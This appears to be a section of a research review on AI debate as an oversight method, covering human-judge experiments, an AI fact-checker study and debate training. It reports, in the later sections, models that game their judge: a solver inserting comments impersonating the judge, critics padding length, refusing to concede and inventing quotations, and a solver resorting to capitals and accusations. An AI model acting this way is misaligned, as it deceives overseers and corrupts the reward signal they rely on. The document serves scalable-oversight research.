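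### Debate with human judges

Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, reading one or two rounds of debate about a passage did not make people significantly more accurate at judging answers. In 2023, debate between skilled humans helped judges who couldn't see the text the debaters were arguing about.

These experiments often compare debate with a rough imitation of ordinary RLHF, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a 2024 study found that judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

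Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Half had mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Participants gave a first verdict on a claim, then questioned either two versions of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one that argued an assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

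*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom took part in only one session. The questions came from ten little-known areas of science and technology. One was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded early research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

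| Share of correct verdicts | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, while a single adviser didn't. The COVID-19 study also shows that a single adviser can mislead judges who start out right. When the adviser argued against them, these judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views changed from right to wrong in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

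The larger gain in the second experiment is less impressive than it looks because its judges started below the 50% they would get by guessing. A debate that only made them unsure would have raised their score. They finished less than eight points above guessing and only about nine points above the judges with one adviser, who had started ten points higher. There is good evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes people reliable.

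Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. With AI judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant.

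Some of debate's advantage may come from showing people both sides rather than from the contest between them. Having two advisers argue separately for opposite answers would test this, and *Confirmation bias* notes that this setup was the strongest alternative to debate in another 2024 study. Style can also sway the judges of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side a persuasive style, such as extra length or jargon. The verdicts of 369 people moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

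### Evidence without a verdict

An AI helper can also supply evidence without arguing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people to mark 1,918 sentences from real AI replies as accurate or inaccurate.

An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

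The researchers then gave people ten forms of help with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better without becoming more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. CriticGPT, an earlier system that writes critiques of AI output, had outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

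As people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them do worse. A developer who tests a helper on new evaluators may therefore overestimate how much it helps experienced ones.

### Training helpers to win

The debaters in the COVID-19 and technology experiments followed written instructions and had not been trained to persuade their judges. The fact-checker had learned to find evidence and assess claims, not to please its readers. But most of these proposals are meant for training, where a helper is rewarded for convincing its judge, so the argument about selection applies to the helper too.

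Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens under that pressure at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems using verdicts from a judge, a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

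Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up, while the version without a critic declined. Training on the real answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap.

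But the first attempts at debate failed in a different way, because the critic's comments got longer and longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players.

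Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Its instructions told it to concede when a solution was correct, but it stopped doing so. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic routinely invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for most of the judge's weakness, but the solver began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

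Experiments differ on how much debate helps judges and how much it manipulates them. A 2024 experiment on reading questions found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier maths problems in 2026, the solutions improved, but the critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a comparison of oversight methods across four games found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less well as the system grew stronger.

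So some of debate's benefit survives training, at least for maths problems with an AI judge and a carefully limited critic. Human judges might be harder to fool than a small Gemini model, or they might tire sooner and care more about tone. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and they expect good arguments to be harder to tell from persuasive ones on subjective questions. They also tried rewarding a critic only when it convinced the judge of the true verdict. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge.
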